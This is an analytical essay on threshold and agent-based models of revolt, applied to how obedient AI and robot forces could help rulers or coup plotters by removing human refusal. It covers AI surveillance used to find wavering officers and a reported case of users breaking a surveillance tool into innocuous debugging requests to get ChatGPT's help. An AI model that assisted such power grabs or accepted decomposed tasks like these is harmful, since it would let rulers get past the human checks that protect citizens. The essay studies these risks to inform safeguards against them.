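The best-known agent-based models of revolt simulate popular uprisings and do not include AI. They therefore apply to coups only if officers deciding whether to obey a plotter behave somewhat like civilians deciding whether to join a crowd.

### One person in a hundred

Most of these models descend from Granovetter's (1978) *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, which gives each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted, the person with threshold 1 joins in, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

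If somebody with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join, and the riot ends there. Newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same. Something similar could be true of armies, and a record of a failed coup doesn't show how close the army came to backing it.

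Granovetter's general rule is a single equation:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of the crowd already rioting at step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or less. If 60 percent are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or less riots at the next step. The riot grows as long as the share of people willing to riot at its present size is larger than the share already rioting, and it stops growing at the first size where the two shares are equal.

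A small change can have a large effect even when thresholds don't run evenly from 0 to 99. Granovetter also tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25 and varied only its standard deviation. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just past that point, it jumps to nearly 100. So if an army's officers became slightly more varied in their willingness to refuse orders, but no more willing on average, the number refusing could go from a handful to nearly all of them.

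Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose that thresholds across a city range evenly from 0 to 99 percent, and that each crowd is a random 100 of its people. In 37 percent of crowds, nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody riots. In another 14 percent, one person has a threshold of zero but nobody has a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. More than half of the crowds therefore have at most one rioter, whereas everyone would riot in a perfectly representative crowd.

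Friendships make the outcome harder to predict. Granovetter modeled their influence by counting each friend as two people. Someone with a threshold of 50 percent won't join a riot when 48 people out of 100 are rioting. But if 20 of the 100 are her friends and 15 of those friends are rioting, she reacts as though 63 people out of 120 were, which is 52.5 percent, and joins. When one of Granovetter's colleagues simulated many such networks, the riot of 100 was very fragile, and the most common result under most settings was a single rioter. The riot of one was more stable and rarely grew beyond five or ten people.

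### People who act out of turn

Everyone in Granovetter's crowd knows their own threshold exactly and never acts a moment too early. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced this with a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold and L is the share already acting, both in percent, while m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. When m is 0.2 and nobody else is acting, someone with a threshold of 10 has about a 12 percent chance of acting at each step, and someone with a threshold of 25 has less than a 1 percent chance. People can also drop out, unlike the rioters in Granovetter's model.

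Macy and Evtushenko found that large crowds become more predictable when people are slightly erratic about following their thresholds. They tested groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people kept strictly to their thresholds, nearly everyone ended up acting in a quarter of the groups, and the rest stalled. When people were slightly erratic, every group reached full participation, usually within 25 steps, because the occasional person who acted too soon filled the gap that would have stopped the cascade. Groups of 1,000 reached full participation in about 10 steps, but groups of 10 stayed unpredictable because they contain too few people for these slips to add up.

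The slips can also start a cascade in a group that has too few people willing to go first. Macy and Evtushenko call this spontaneous instigation and suggest it might help explain surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

Soldiers can appear to refuse orders by accident. A battalion that never received its orders looks, to the battalion next to it, like one that refused them. If these results carry over to real armies, a conspiracy of ten colonels is much harder to predict than a garrison of thousands, and a leader can't count on refusals stalling in a garrison that is privately inclined to refuse. But the model assumes that everyone can see exactly how many others have acted, which commanders usually try hard to prevent.

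### Why nobody saw it coming

Granovetter took thresholds as given. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, offered an account of where they come from. Kuran, an economist, gives each person a private preference, the one they would express in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which is what they tell other people. Calling yourself a supporter of the government when you aren't is preference falsification. It protects you, but it costs something in self-respect. In Kuran's model a person sides openly with the opposition when

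F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

S is the share of people whom everyone expects to oppose the government openly, and x is how strongly this person privately opposes it, from 0 to 1. F and f are the rewards, such as safety, company and favours, for siding with the opposition and with the government, respectively. Each reward grows with the size of its camp. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when the person's public and private views match.

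An invented example shows how this produces a threshold. Each side's reward runs from 2 points when it has no supporters to 10 when it has everyone, and complete honesty is worth 6. When everybody supports the government, a woman who detests it gets 10 points for pretending and only 8 for speaking out, so she pretends. She will speak out once she expects more than one person in eight to do so. Someone whose private opposition is 0.7 out of 1 waits until the figure passes 35 percent. Until then both look loyal, because their neighbours can't see their thresholds.

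Rising anger can therefore prepare a revolution without starting one. In one of Kuran's examples, people with a fifth of the population's total influence want the opposition's full programme, but nobody says so, and the country looks completely calm from outside. If an event made people expect more than 15 percent open opposition, everyone would openly join the opposition, while a smaller shift in expectations would fade. Kuran measures how explosive such a situation is by subtracting the shift needed to start the swing from the size of the possible swing, which here gives 1 − 0.15, or 0.85.

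Iran is Kuran's best case. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure, and 16 months later he was in exile. In June 1978 the Shah believed that the demonstrators were a fanatical fringe. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the opposition from abroad, told close associates that spring that the regime would probably suppress the unrest, and in December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Lenin made a similar mistake early in 1917, when he told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's revolution. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people's silence had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

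These stories fit the theory well, but it is hard to think of evidence from a calm country that would count against it, since hidden opposition looks the same as no opposition. Hindsight makes the theory even harder to test, because after a revolution people have good reason to say they had always hated the old regime, and historians then find plenty of causes for its fall.

Kuran was explaining revolutions and excluded coups that merely replace one set of leaders with another. But his model gives people different weights, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, and a small but influential share of the population can carry a revolution. The officers and officials on whom a coup depends are an extreme case of such a group. They have strong reasons to hide their views from one another, so a plotter sounding them out can't tell who is loyal to the regime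 and who is only afraid of it. Rulers have the same problem, which is one reason an AI that could read officers' private messages would be so valuable to whichever side had it.

### Rebels and police on a grid

Granovetter and Kuran mainly used equations. Epstein (2002), in *Modeling civil violence*, instead simulated people moving around a 40-by-40 grid whose opposite edges connect. Civilians occupy about 70 percent of the squares, or roughly 1,100 people, and in the basic runs police occupy another 4 percent. Each turn, everybody moves to a random free square within sight. Police then arrest a random rebel they can see, and civilians decide whether to rebel.

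A civilian's decision takes three small calculations. The first gives the grievance G:

G = H(1 − L)

The computer draws each person's hardship, H, at random between 0 and 1. L is the government's legitimacy, also between 0 and 1, and everyone perceives it the same way. Hardship alone doesn't make people angry at a government they consider legitimate. Epstein gives the example of Britain during the Blitz.

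Next comes the chance of arrest, P:

P = 1 − exp(−k·C/A)

C is the number of police the civilian can see, and A is the number of rebels, counting the civilian as one. Epstein sets k at about 2.3 so that a lone rebel facing one officer has a 90 percent chance of arrest. Joining the rebels becomes safer as their number per officer rises.

The last quantity is the net risk, N = R·P, where R is the person's dislike of risk, also drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person rebels if G − N exceeds a threshold T, which Epstein sets at 0.1.

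Suppose a woman has a hardship of 0.7 and a risk aversion of 0.5, and her government's legitimacy is 0.6. Her grievance (G) is 0.7 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.28. If she sees one officer for every rebel, her chance of arrest is 0.9 and her net risk (N) is 0.45. G − N is then −0.17, so she stays quiet. If she sees one officer for every ten rebels, her chance of arrest falls to about 0.21 and her net risk to about 0.10. G − N is then about 0.18, so she rebels even though her grievance has not changed.

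Her threshold T never changes, but her threshold in Granovetter's sense, the number of others who must rebel before she will, depends on how many police she can see. With one officer in view, she joins once there would be six rebels including herself, because five would leave her at 0.096, just short of 0.1. With two officers in view she needs eleven, and with none she rebels alone. Adding police therefore raises this second threshold for everyone who can see them, and moving police away lowers it again.

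In Epstein's model, angry civilians went quiet when police came near and rebelled again when they left. The rules don't mention this behavior, which matches Kuran's preference falsification and arises from arithmetic. Rebellion was also irregular, with long calm stretches and sudden outbursts. Epstein counted an outburst whenever more than 50 people were rebelling. Over a run of 100,000 turns, the gaps between outbursts averaged 60 turns, with a standard deviation of 55. Outbursts started where rebels gathered by chance in a place with few police, which is the model's explanation for curfews and bans on assembly.

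This stop-and-start pattern is characteristic of Epstein's model. *VISA* (2026) proposes a standard way of describing simulations so that machines can rebuild them, and tests it on that model. The goal is to reproduce the pattern, since the exact course of any run depends on random draws.

### A slow decline and a sudden one

Epstein then compared two ways for a government to lose legitimacy. In one run, legitimacy fell from 0.9 to 0.2 in steps of 0.01 per turn. No large rebellion broke out, but the number of people in jail rose. In another run, legitimacy stayed at 0.9 for 77 turns and then dropped to 0.7 at once. This smaller loss set off a large rebellion, and more people ended up in jail than in the first run.

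At a legitimacy of 0.9, the angriest possible person has a grievance of 0.1, which doesn't exceed the threshold T, so nobody rebels even when there are no police around. If legitimacy slips to 0.89, only people with hardship above 0.91 could rebel. They make up about 9 percent of the population, and most of them can see police. The few who do rebel are alone and go to jail. If legitimacy instead drops straight to 0.7, two thirds of the population become potential rebels in the same turn. Some of them are next to each other, which makes rebellion safer for the people around them.

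Epstein concludes that a revolutionary does better to save up for one dramatic exposé than to publish small scandals every day. A leader planning a self-coup could draw the opposite lesson and take power in small steps, which is close to the quiet end of democracy that Rosa Brooks expected after her exercises. But in these two runs, prisoners were never released. In some of Epstein's other runs, they return after a while, just as aggrieved as before, and under those rules a slow decline in legitimacy might only postpone the uprising.

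Cutting the police produced a different result. Epstein held legitimacy at 0.8 and removed officers gradually. Little happened at first, but eventually one more small cut set off rebellion across the whole society. Making the cuts gradually did not prevent this, probably because each one makes rebellion safer and leaves fewer officers to arrest the first rebels. Epstein connects this with Tocqueville's remark that peoples often revolt when an oppressive government relaxes its control.

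This finding matters most for coups, because an officer who stops obeying would have the same effect in the model as one who is removed. A few defections could have no visible effect until one more sets off an uprising. However, Epstein's police never defect, and the model contains no government to overthrow. Epstein acknowledges this and claims only to describe decentralised upheaval. The model can show when people will take to the streets, but not whether the regime will fall as a result.

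### When factions walk out

In *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (2014), Lawson and Oak modelled the people at the top. The actors are factions, such as provinces, noble houses or political groups, and a state is whatever set of factions currently accepts its rules. The journal article first appeared as a 2013 preprint titled *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states*.

Every faction produces the same amount. Those that cooperate put it into a common pool, which is shared out in proportion to each faction's power. A faction that defects keeps its own produce, minus a penalty for conflict. Each round, every faction chooses whichever option would give it more if no other faction changed its choice. Power then shifts towards the factions that received most, with a bonus for those that defected. While every faction cooperates, the strong therefore get steadily stronger and the weak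 weaker. Power evens out again during a breakdown.

In the paper's standard case, each of the 11 factions produces 9.1 percent of the total. A faction that defects loses 2 percentage points of that and keeps 7.1 percent. As long as everyone else cooperates, a faction does better to defect once its share of power falls below 7.1 percent.

Suppose the weakest faction has 7.0 percent of the power and leaves. It takes an eleventh of the produce with it but gives up only a 7 percent claim on the pool, so everyone who remains gets a little less, and the break-even point rises from 7.09 to 7.25 percent. A faction with 7.2 percent, which was above the old break-even point, now leaves too, and the new one is 7.44. A third with 7.4 percent follows, and the break-even point rises to 7.64. The shares of power are invented, but the rest follows from Lawson and Oak's rules. Each exit raises the break-even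 point by more than the one before, so a cascade, once under way, tends to finish.

Most exits don't start a cascade. If the next-weakest faction has 9 percent of the power, the first defector leaves alone and the state carries on. But even a lone exit does damage, because the weaker factions that stayed lose the most power and end up closer to leaving. A cascade requires many factions to be close to leaving at once, which happens when the leader has taken nearly as much power as the others will tolerate. If each of the ten others held just over 7.1 percent, the leader would have about 29 percent, more than three times an equal share. Lawson and Oak conclude that a state is least stable when its leadership is at its most powerful and so best able to wage foreign wars or rule by decree.

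The model cycles through cooperation, collapse, general defection and recovery. Lawson and Oak had no suitable data to test it on, so they changed the rules to see whether the cycle persisted. It persisted with any number of factions above two, with unequal resources, with small random errors in decisions, and with a penalty that weakened with distance from the capital. With the weakening penalty, the state could fall apart from the outside in or from the inside out. Moderate randomness made collapses irregular and sometimes led to a change of leader, while high randomness prevented states from forming.

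Lawson and Oak then compared the pattern with history. Xerxes inherited the Persian empire near its height and had to put down revolts in Babylonia and Egypt. Alexander's empire broke up violently after 323 BC, and the Mongol empire divided after its great conquests. Rome had a weak emperor and military revolts after the autocratic Domitian, and a long civil war after Commodus. As examples of the cascade itself, they cite the Seleucid empire in the first century BC, whose most distant vassals seceded first in a wave of defections, and Byzantium, where one usurper's rebellion often preceded others elsewhere.

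Lawson and Oak admit that they chose these examples selectively. A bigger problem is that every collapsed state was at its peak at some earlier date, so it is easy to find collapses that followed displays of strength. Testing the claim would require also counting the strong states that didn't collapse in the following decades. Lawson and Oak say that proper validation needs data that historians haven't yet put into usable form.

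The model also gives a leader very few options. Force appears only as a cost, so the leader can't crush the first defector before the second one moves. The leader can't give up some power to keep the others loyal either. These limits make collapse inevitable, and the state breaks apart without anyone taking it over, unlike in a coup.

A less noticed part of Lawson and Oak's preprint is more relevant to self-coups. In it, two factions plan for the long term and choose to be either passive, sharing the leadership over time as democratic parties do, or aggressive, cooperating only when in charge. A faction does best by being aggressive against a passive one, and both do worst when both are aggressive. These payoffs are closer to the game of chicken, although Lawson and Oak call this a form of the prisoner's dilemma. A passive faction facing an aggressive one still does better than it would by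 being aggressive too. A leader who refuses ever to hand over power could therefore expect the others to put up with it, at least if they think only of their own resources.

### When the police can change sides

Later modellers extended Epstein's model so that the regime can fall. Alessandro Moro added armed revolutionaries in *Understanding the Dynamics of Violent Political Revolutions in an Agent-Based Framework* (2016), and Chenoweth, Hocking and Marks adapted his model to peaceful protest in *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy* (2022). Chenoweth and her colleagues wanted to know why Mongolia's democracy movement of 1989–90 won with less than 1 percent of the population taking part, while Bahrain's in 2011 lost with up to 7 percent.

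Their grid also has 40 by 40 squares, and each agent sees up to four squares in any direction. Besides civilians and police there are activists, who never give up, and pillars, the political, business and social elites whose cooperation the regime needs. Civilians decide much as Epstein's do, with one addition. A civilian joins when

G × PP > f + C

where G is grievance, C is the cost (the chance of arrest times the dislike of risk), f is a fixed threshold and PP is peer pressure, which grows with the number of protesters nearby up to a maximum of 1. With no protesters in view, peer pressure is zero and nobody joins, however angry they are. This world has no spontaneous instigation, and somebody committed has to begin.

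Police and pillars defect when protesters exceed a certain share of the people around them. An officer with a 20 percent threshold and 30 people in view would defect if seven of them were protesters. Defectors never go back, and police who defect stop making arrests. Each time police kill a protester, the government's legitimacy falls by 1 percent of its current value, so 69 deaths would halve it. The resistance wins when enough pillars have defected, and the regime wins if every activist dies or time runs out.

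Chenoweth and colleagues compared three strategies for activists: recruiting as many people as possible quickly, relying on committed protesters to inspire others, and seeking out pillars and protesting near them. The third produced the most defections, even for small campaigns, and worked better still when activists knew which pillars were least loyal. A small movement that protests near pillars could therefore achieve more than a large one that doesn't, which would be one explanation for the outcomes in Mongolia and Bahrain.

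The researchers chose several settings, including the fixed threshold of 0.0706, because they best matched the record of 110 nonviolent campaigns against governments between 1945 and 2014. The model's agreement with those campaigns is therefore partly built in, and doesn't show that it can forecast new ones. The advantage of standing near pillars is also partly built in, because the resistance wins by persuading pillars, and pillars respond only to protesters near them. The more informative results are the size of this advantage for small movements and how much it depends on knowing who is wavering.

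That knowledge would be at least as useful to a plotter, who needs a few key officers rather than a crowd. Exclusive access to AI might give this kind of advantage. Chenoweth and colleagues say they didn't model what regimes do to prevent defections, and a regime with the same information could replace the waverers before anyone reached them.

Physical distance is a crude stand-in for who influences whom, so other researchers have replaced the grid with a network of ties. *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025), based on the Arab uprisings that began in Tunisia, connects individuals to each other and to their oppressors, and includes a parameter for how ready people are to rebel despite repression. Above a critical value of that parameter, the calm state becomes unstable, and a single local event, such as a street vendor's suicide, can set off a revolt. The change is more abrupt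 if people can also form ties in groups of three. Mobilisation creates new ties, some of which last, so the authorities need harsher repression to regain control than they would have needed to prevent the revolt. This suggests that a usurper who deploys forces before a crowd forms would need less violence than one who waits.

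## What happens in the models when machines replace soldiers and officials?

The police in Epstein's model already behave like machines in that they never change sides, whereas the officers in Chenoweth and colleagues' model can. Advanced AI might let a ruler replace officers who can desert with machines that can't.

Davidson and colleagues argue that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and that without it a head of state or a general could stage a coup much more easily. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a dictator builds an army and police force of drones and robots that follow every order. Davidson and colleagues add that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce every minor rule against his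 opponents and replace the officials in bodies that exist to restrain him, such as an electoral commission.

Gartzke reached a similar conclusion earlier, in the slides for *Democracy and Robots* (2020). He reasons that military automation makes it easier for a government to repress its own people, and that the government has less reason to keep the public content when people are less valuable as workers and soldiers. None of these works contains a simulation.

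### Orders that soldiers refused, and orders they obeyed

On 8 October 1989, with protests spreading across East Germany, its leader Erich Honecker and his security minister Erich Mielke ordered the Stasi, the secret police, to detain large numbers of citizens indefinitely. The Stasi was the world's largest secret police relative to population, but according to *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024), its local offices ignored the order, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later.

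In Tunisia in January 2011, disobedience by the security forces decided the outcome of the uprising within a day. According to an article on the history site Brewminate, it began with an elite police unit guarding the Ministry of Interior against the biggest demonstration so far. When the protesters marched on to the presidential palace, other security forces began to disobey too, and President Zine el Abidine Ben Ali fled hours later. This resembles a threshold cascade, though the units may have been reacting separately to the same enormous crowd.

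Cases in which troops obeyed are at least as well known. Soviet forces crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, and the Chinese army cleared Tiananmen Square in 1989. In Bahrain in 2011, the security services suppressed mass protests with help from neighbouring states. Iran's protests of January 2026 reached all 31 provinces and were the largest since 1979. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) attributes the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, in a crackdown that may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

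In Hungary, Bahrain and Iran, the ruler's side included foreigners, who had less reason to sympathise with the crowd. Rulers also build riot police and personal guards alongside the army, and recruit them by ethnicity, sect or personal loyalty. Rulers have long looked for substitutes for unreliable soldiers, so robots would continue an old practice. But robots would change the supply of substitutes, because there are a limited number of loyal relatives and willing militiamen, and all of them expect something in return.

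Soldiers don't always refuse orders out of conscience. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) summarises a study of the Arab uprisings by the political scientist Zoltan Barany, who explained an army's choice by its professionalism, its standing relative to the other security services, and what it would lose in a revolution. In Bahrain and Syria, officers tended to come from the same minority as the rulers and had a lot to lose. Human refusal is therefore an unreliable check on rulers. Its largest effect may be to deter them from giving orders they expect soldiers to disobey, and historians can't count orders that were never given.

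### What unreliable people cost a ruler

None of the models in this section contains an AI system, but several contain security forces that waver, desert or steal, so one can ask what would change if those forces stopped doing so.

Harkness and DeVore's *Teaching the Military and Revolutions* describes a classroom exercise in which four teams of students play a dictatorship, its army and two opposition movements. To win, a team or coalition must hold most of the eight centres of power in the capital. Protesters can fraternise with a nearby army unit, which joins them if they roll a six. Riot police who attack protesters win 67 percent of the time, or 17 percent if the protesters have built barricades.

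An army unit that faces fraternising protesters has a one in six chance of deserting each turn, or a 52 percent chance over four turns. Replacing a fifth of the army with machines in this game would prevent only a fifth of the desertions, because one unit's desertion doesn't make the next unit more likely to desert. If soldiers do influence each other's decisions to desert, automation would prevent a larger share.

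In the students' first game, the army's reluctance also forced the dictator to share power, an effect the dice don't capture. The army neither deserted nor helped. The government, which felt outnumbered the whole time, gave up on the army and made a pact with the religious opposition, whose leaders got a larger role in a new constitution. The dictator survived, but he made the pact because he needed support, and a dictator with robots might not have offered it.

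Dragu and Gieczewski study a quieter form of disobedience. In their model a ruler gives a security chief a budget, and the chief decides how much to spend on protecting the regime and how much to steal. The amount that the chief spends on security is

S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ)

or nothing, if that comes out negative. B is the budget, α is how effective the spending is, and γ is the share of the chief's wealth that would vanish if the regime fell. The regime survives with probability αS. Say that α is 1, the budget is 0.5 and the chief would lose 80 percent of his wealth in a revolution. He spends 0.125 on security, so the regime has a one-in-eight chance of surviving. A force that spent the whole budget as instructed would raise this to one in two. Even a chief with everything to lose would steal half the budget, because he protects the regime only to keep what he has taken.

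A ruler could gain a great deal from replacing soldiers with machines even if no soldier would ever refuse to shoot. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, pointed out that autonomous weapons don't need pay raises. But the people who sell and maintain them will ask for more money, and corrupt procurement officials can steal from a robot budget as easily as from any other.

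Paine's *Crafting the Dictator's Military* formally models a ruler's choice between a professional army, which is better at putting down outside threats, and a personally loyal one, which is less likely to stage a coup. Obedient machines would appear to offer both advantages.

But a perfectly loyal force can still lose if it is outfought. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Violent Political Revolutions in an Agent-Based Framework*, the police fight until they die, so they already act as machines would. The model has 64 police and 48 hidden revolutionaries, who rise up once rebels of all kinds outnumber police by more than 1.2 to 1, which takes at least 29 rebelling civilians. After that, the result depends on how often each side kills its targets. In one run, police had a 0.4 probability of killing a revolutionary they targeted, and revolutionaries had a 0.3 probability of killing police.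 Every officer died and the government fell. When the police's probability was 0.9, many officers still died and the country fell into anarchy. The government clearly won only in the run where the revolutionaries' probability was also cut to 0.1. Each result comes from a single run.

### Twenty machines among a hundred units

Granovetter's thresholds can be used to work out how machines would affect a cascade. The forces and thresholds in this example are invented.

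In an army of 100 units with thresholds from 0 to 99, the same pattern as Granovetter's rioters, all 100 would eventually refuse an unlawful order. If 20 units chosen at random are replaced with machines that never defect, the cascade stops at the first machine it reaches. For example, if the first machine has replaced the unit with threshold 3, units 0, 1 and 2 refuse, but a human unit with threshold 4 does not, because it needs four earlier refusals and there have been only three.

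Automating a fifth of this army ends almost all of its resistance, with about four units refusing on average (80/21, or 3.8). In a fifth of the draws no unit refuses, because a machine has replaced the only one willing to go first. More than ten units refuse in only about 7 percent of draws.

Another army of 100 units has two units at each threshold from 0 to 49, and machines again replace 20 at random. If a machine replaces one of a pair, the other can still refuse, and refusals beyond the number needed at each threshold add up and make up for later gaps. All 80 human units refuse in about 94 percent of draws. In most of the other draws, machines have replaced both of the units willing to refuse first.

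The reason for the difference is simple. In the first army, each refusal brings in one more unit on average, which is just enough to keep the cascade going. With a fifth of the units automated, each refusal brings in only 0.8, and the cascade dies. In the second army thresholds lie twice as close together, so each refusal brings in two units, or 1.6 after automation. In Granovetter's notation, if a is the automated share, the rule becomes

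r(t + 1) = (1 − a) × F[r(t)]

The second army's cascade should therefore fail once half the units are machines, and it usually does. Every human unit refuses in 83 percent of draws with 30 machines, 59 percent with 40, and under 8 percent with 50. A ruler who automated this army gradually would see its reliability change little at first and then rise sharply.

Human error isn't enough to produce a large cascade of refusals in the first army. Macy and Evtushenko found that people who are slightly erratic about their thresholds can fill the gaps in a cascade. But if the army's 80 human units follow Macy and Evtushenko's formula, with m at 0.2, the number refusing settles at about six on average. Without machines, it would slowly climb to nearly 90.

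Nobody has measured the thresholds of a real army, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since officers who would refuse have good reason to hide it. Automating a fifth of the force could therefore be far more than a usurper needs or far too little. Thresholds also don't determine how many obedient units a usurper needs. In the second army, 80 units refuse and 20 machine units carry on, but the leader may not need the other 80 if 20 can hold the capital.

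### Choosing whom to replace

Random replacement also wastes machines. A leader who knew every unit's threshold could stop the cascade in the first army with one machine, by replacing the unit with threshold 0. Stopping it in the second army would take two. So a leader most needs to know which units would act first, and AI surveillance might reveal this.

Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI surveillance can pick out the threats in a whole population. If one citizen in 100,000 is a real threat, a system that is right 99 percent of the time and scans a million people will catch most of the ten threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then either ignore the alarms or investigate them and create new grievances. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI doesn't remove this trade-off, because threats are rare. People also change their behaviour once they know what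 the system looks for, and officials enter whatever numbers their superiors want.

This argument is persuasive for crowds but much weaker for armies. Suppose 250 of 5,000 officers would refuse an unlawful order early. The same system would flag about 248 of them and 48 loyal officers, so five flags in six would be right. If the system were right only 90 percent of the time, about two thirds of its flags would be wrong, but a ruthless leader might accept that. If the first system were looking for ten active plotters among the 5,000, only one flag in six would be right. Its flags are therefore more reliable for finding hesitant subordinates, who are common, than for finding conspirators.

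A leader who acts against people wrongly flagged as disloyal can make things worse. *How Loyalty Trials Shape Allegiance to Political Order* (Reul and Bhavnani 2023) uses an agent-based model to study when trials of suspected traitors produce conformity and when they produce defection. One of its central concerns is the prosecution of innocent people. Machines could also reduce this problem if the leader replaces the suspects with them and doesn't need the goodwill of the people who remain.

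The public is a different matter, because a leader can't replace it. Dragu and Lupu (2023), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, use game theory to study digital technology that helps opponents to mobilise as well as helping the state to stop them in advance. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, concentrate on surveillance, in a model with 100,000 simulated people. Each person decides how much dissent to express, from 0 to 1. The authority chooses how much it tolerates (τ), how much it sees (ν) and how severely it punishes (ψ). If the punishment is the same for every offence, people who want to express more than the authority tolerates will either keep to the limit or, if they are bold enough, say what they think. They speak freely when their desired dissent is above

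d = (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

where β is their boldness. Take a person with a boldness of 2, facing a tolerance of 0.2 and a severity of 1. If surveillance is 0.1, she speaks freely when her desired dissent is above 0.45. If surveillance rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the figure rises to 0.68, and everyone in between falls silent.

Daymude and colleagues prove that the authority can always silence everybody, without ever having to punish anyone, if it tolerates no dissent, sees everything and threatens a severe enough punishment. They assume that the threat is fully credible, and their model has no police who might refuse to carry it out. A state whose officers ignore arrest orders, as the Stasi's did, can't make that threat, but a state with automated enforcement might be able to.

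They also simulated an authority that starts with a moderate policy and keeps whichever small changes reduce its costs. In one run, it stopped punishing people and was tolerating all dissent by about round 250. It then gradually tightened its rules, and people censored themselves to stay within them. By round 5,000 it had suppressed nearly all dissent. When the population was bold on average and its desire to dissent was moderate, however, the authority almost never reached suppression, because punishing so many people early on cost too much. Each punishment costs this authority as much as it costs the person punished. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance at scale. If AI did the same for punishment, the simulated authority would act as if it cared more about dissent, and a bold population would have less protection.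 The runs described here don't vary the cost of punishment.

### Machines that change sides together

The machines in the worked example never defect. A real automated force could fail in ways a human force can't, because many of its units would run the same software. Davidson and colleagues warn that if one company's AI designs most military systems in a hurry, a few vulnerabilities might be enough to compromise most of them.

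In the army with thresholds from 0 to 99, the 20 machines nearly always protect the leader while they obey him. If somebody hacks all 20 and they stop obeying at the same moment, units with thresholds up to 20 also refuse. Their refusal brings in more units, until the whole army has deserted him. This happens in every possible draw, because there are never enough gaps left in the thresholds to stop it.

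If the machines come from two suppliers and only one supplier's ten change sides, the cascade stops on average at about 52 units. Buying from several suppliers, which Davidson and colleagues recommend as protection against coups, would therefore also protect a usurper from losing everything at once. (It is still a good idea, because a usurper would have to compromise more than one supplier in the first place.)

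*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the objection further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It holds that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty, because AI agents lack the fear, gratitude and ambition that keep human subordinates in line. The state would also have more unemployed and disaffected citizens to manage. This may be right about the long run, but someone staging a coup needs the machines to obey for perhaps a week.

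### The people behind the machines

A robot unit still needs people to fuel, arm and repair it, at least until robots can do that too. Gartzke observes that mechanisation has so far increased the amount of thinking that war requires. If each machine unit in the example depends on a human crew with its own threshold, and stops when that crew walks out, the gaps disappear and the cascade runs as it did before automation. The outcome therefore depends on how many people the leader still needs, regardless of the number of robots.

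Whether a strike works also depends on how long the seizure of power takes. A mechanic who refuses to work can't stop a robot that is already fuelled. A coup that takes a few days could succeed before any strike took effect, while a self-coup that takes a year would give mechanics, programmers and power station workers many chances to refuse. Davidson and colleagues expect those jobs to be automated eventually too, and strikes would then lose their force. A plotter today has to keep rewarding the colonels who helped him, but one with a fully automated state could discard even his closest allies.

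Command is easier to arrange in advance. Davidson and colleagues suggest that small groups of autonomous weapons could answer to different junior officers, so that a general could use large numbers of them only by going through human subordinates. Another possibility is to require several people to approve any large operation and to let a court veto it. Under the first arrangement, each machine unit again has a human threshold, that of the junior officer who commands it. The leader would have an incentive to choose officers with very high thresholds.

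### Machines that refuse

AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders themselves. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should reject illegal actions even when these would serve the person they work for, as the law already expects of human agents. Anthropic has written something similar into the training of its language model, Claude, whose intended values and behaviour Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe in *Claude's Constitution*. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters", and tells it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

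A machine that refuses regardless of what the other units do has a threshold of zero. If all 20 machines in the first army refuse an unlawful order, the calculation is the same as if someone had hacked them, and the rest of the army joins them in every draw. Law-following machines could be a much stronger check than the soldiers they replaced, who mostly wait to see what their colleagues do.

Human officers who receive a doubtful order with a legal opinion attached will disagree about it, and a few may refuse. Identical machines would probably all judge it the same way, so either all would refuse or all would obey. Davidson and colleagues suggest testing military systems on a huge range of such orders, including absurd ones, before deployment. More speculatively, they propose that AI weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave only human soldiers to respond to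 any domestic uprising.

People can also break an objectionable job into harmless-looking pieces. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) recounts a case reported by OpenAI in which users had ChatGPT debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The users, whose accounts OpenAI later banned, also had ChatGPT help draft promotional material that described sending the results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests abroad. Fixing a bug looks much the same whoever the software is for. An AI system might receive only a list of coordinates or a request to optimise a patrol route, without seeing the crowd that a soldier would see.

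### When the other side has AI too

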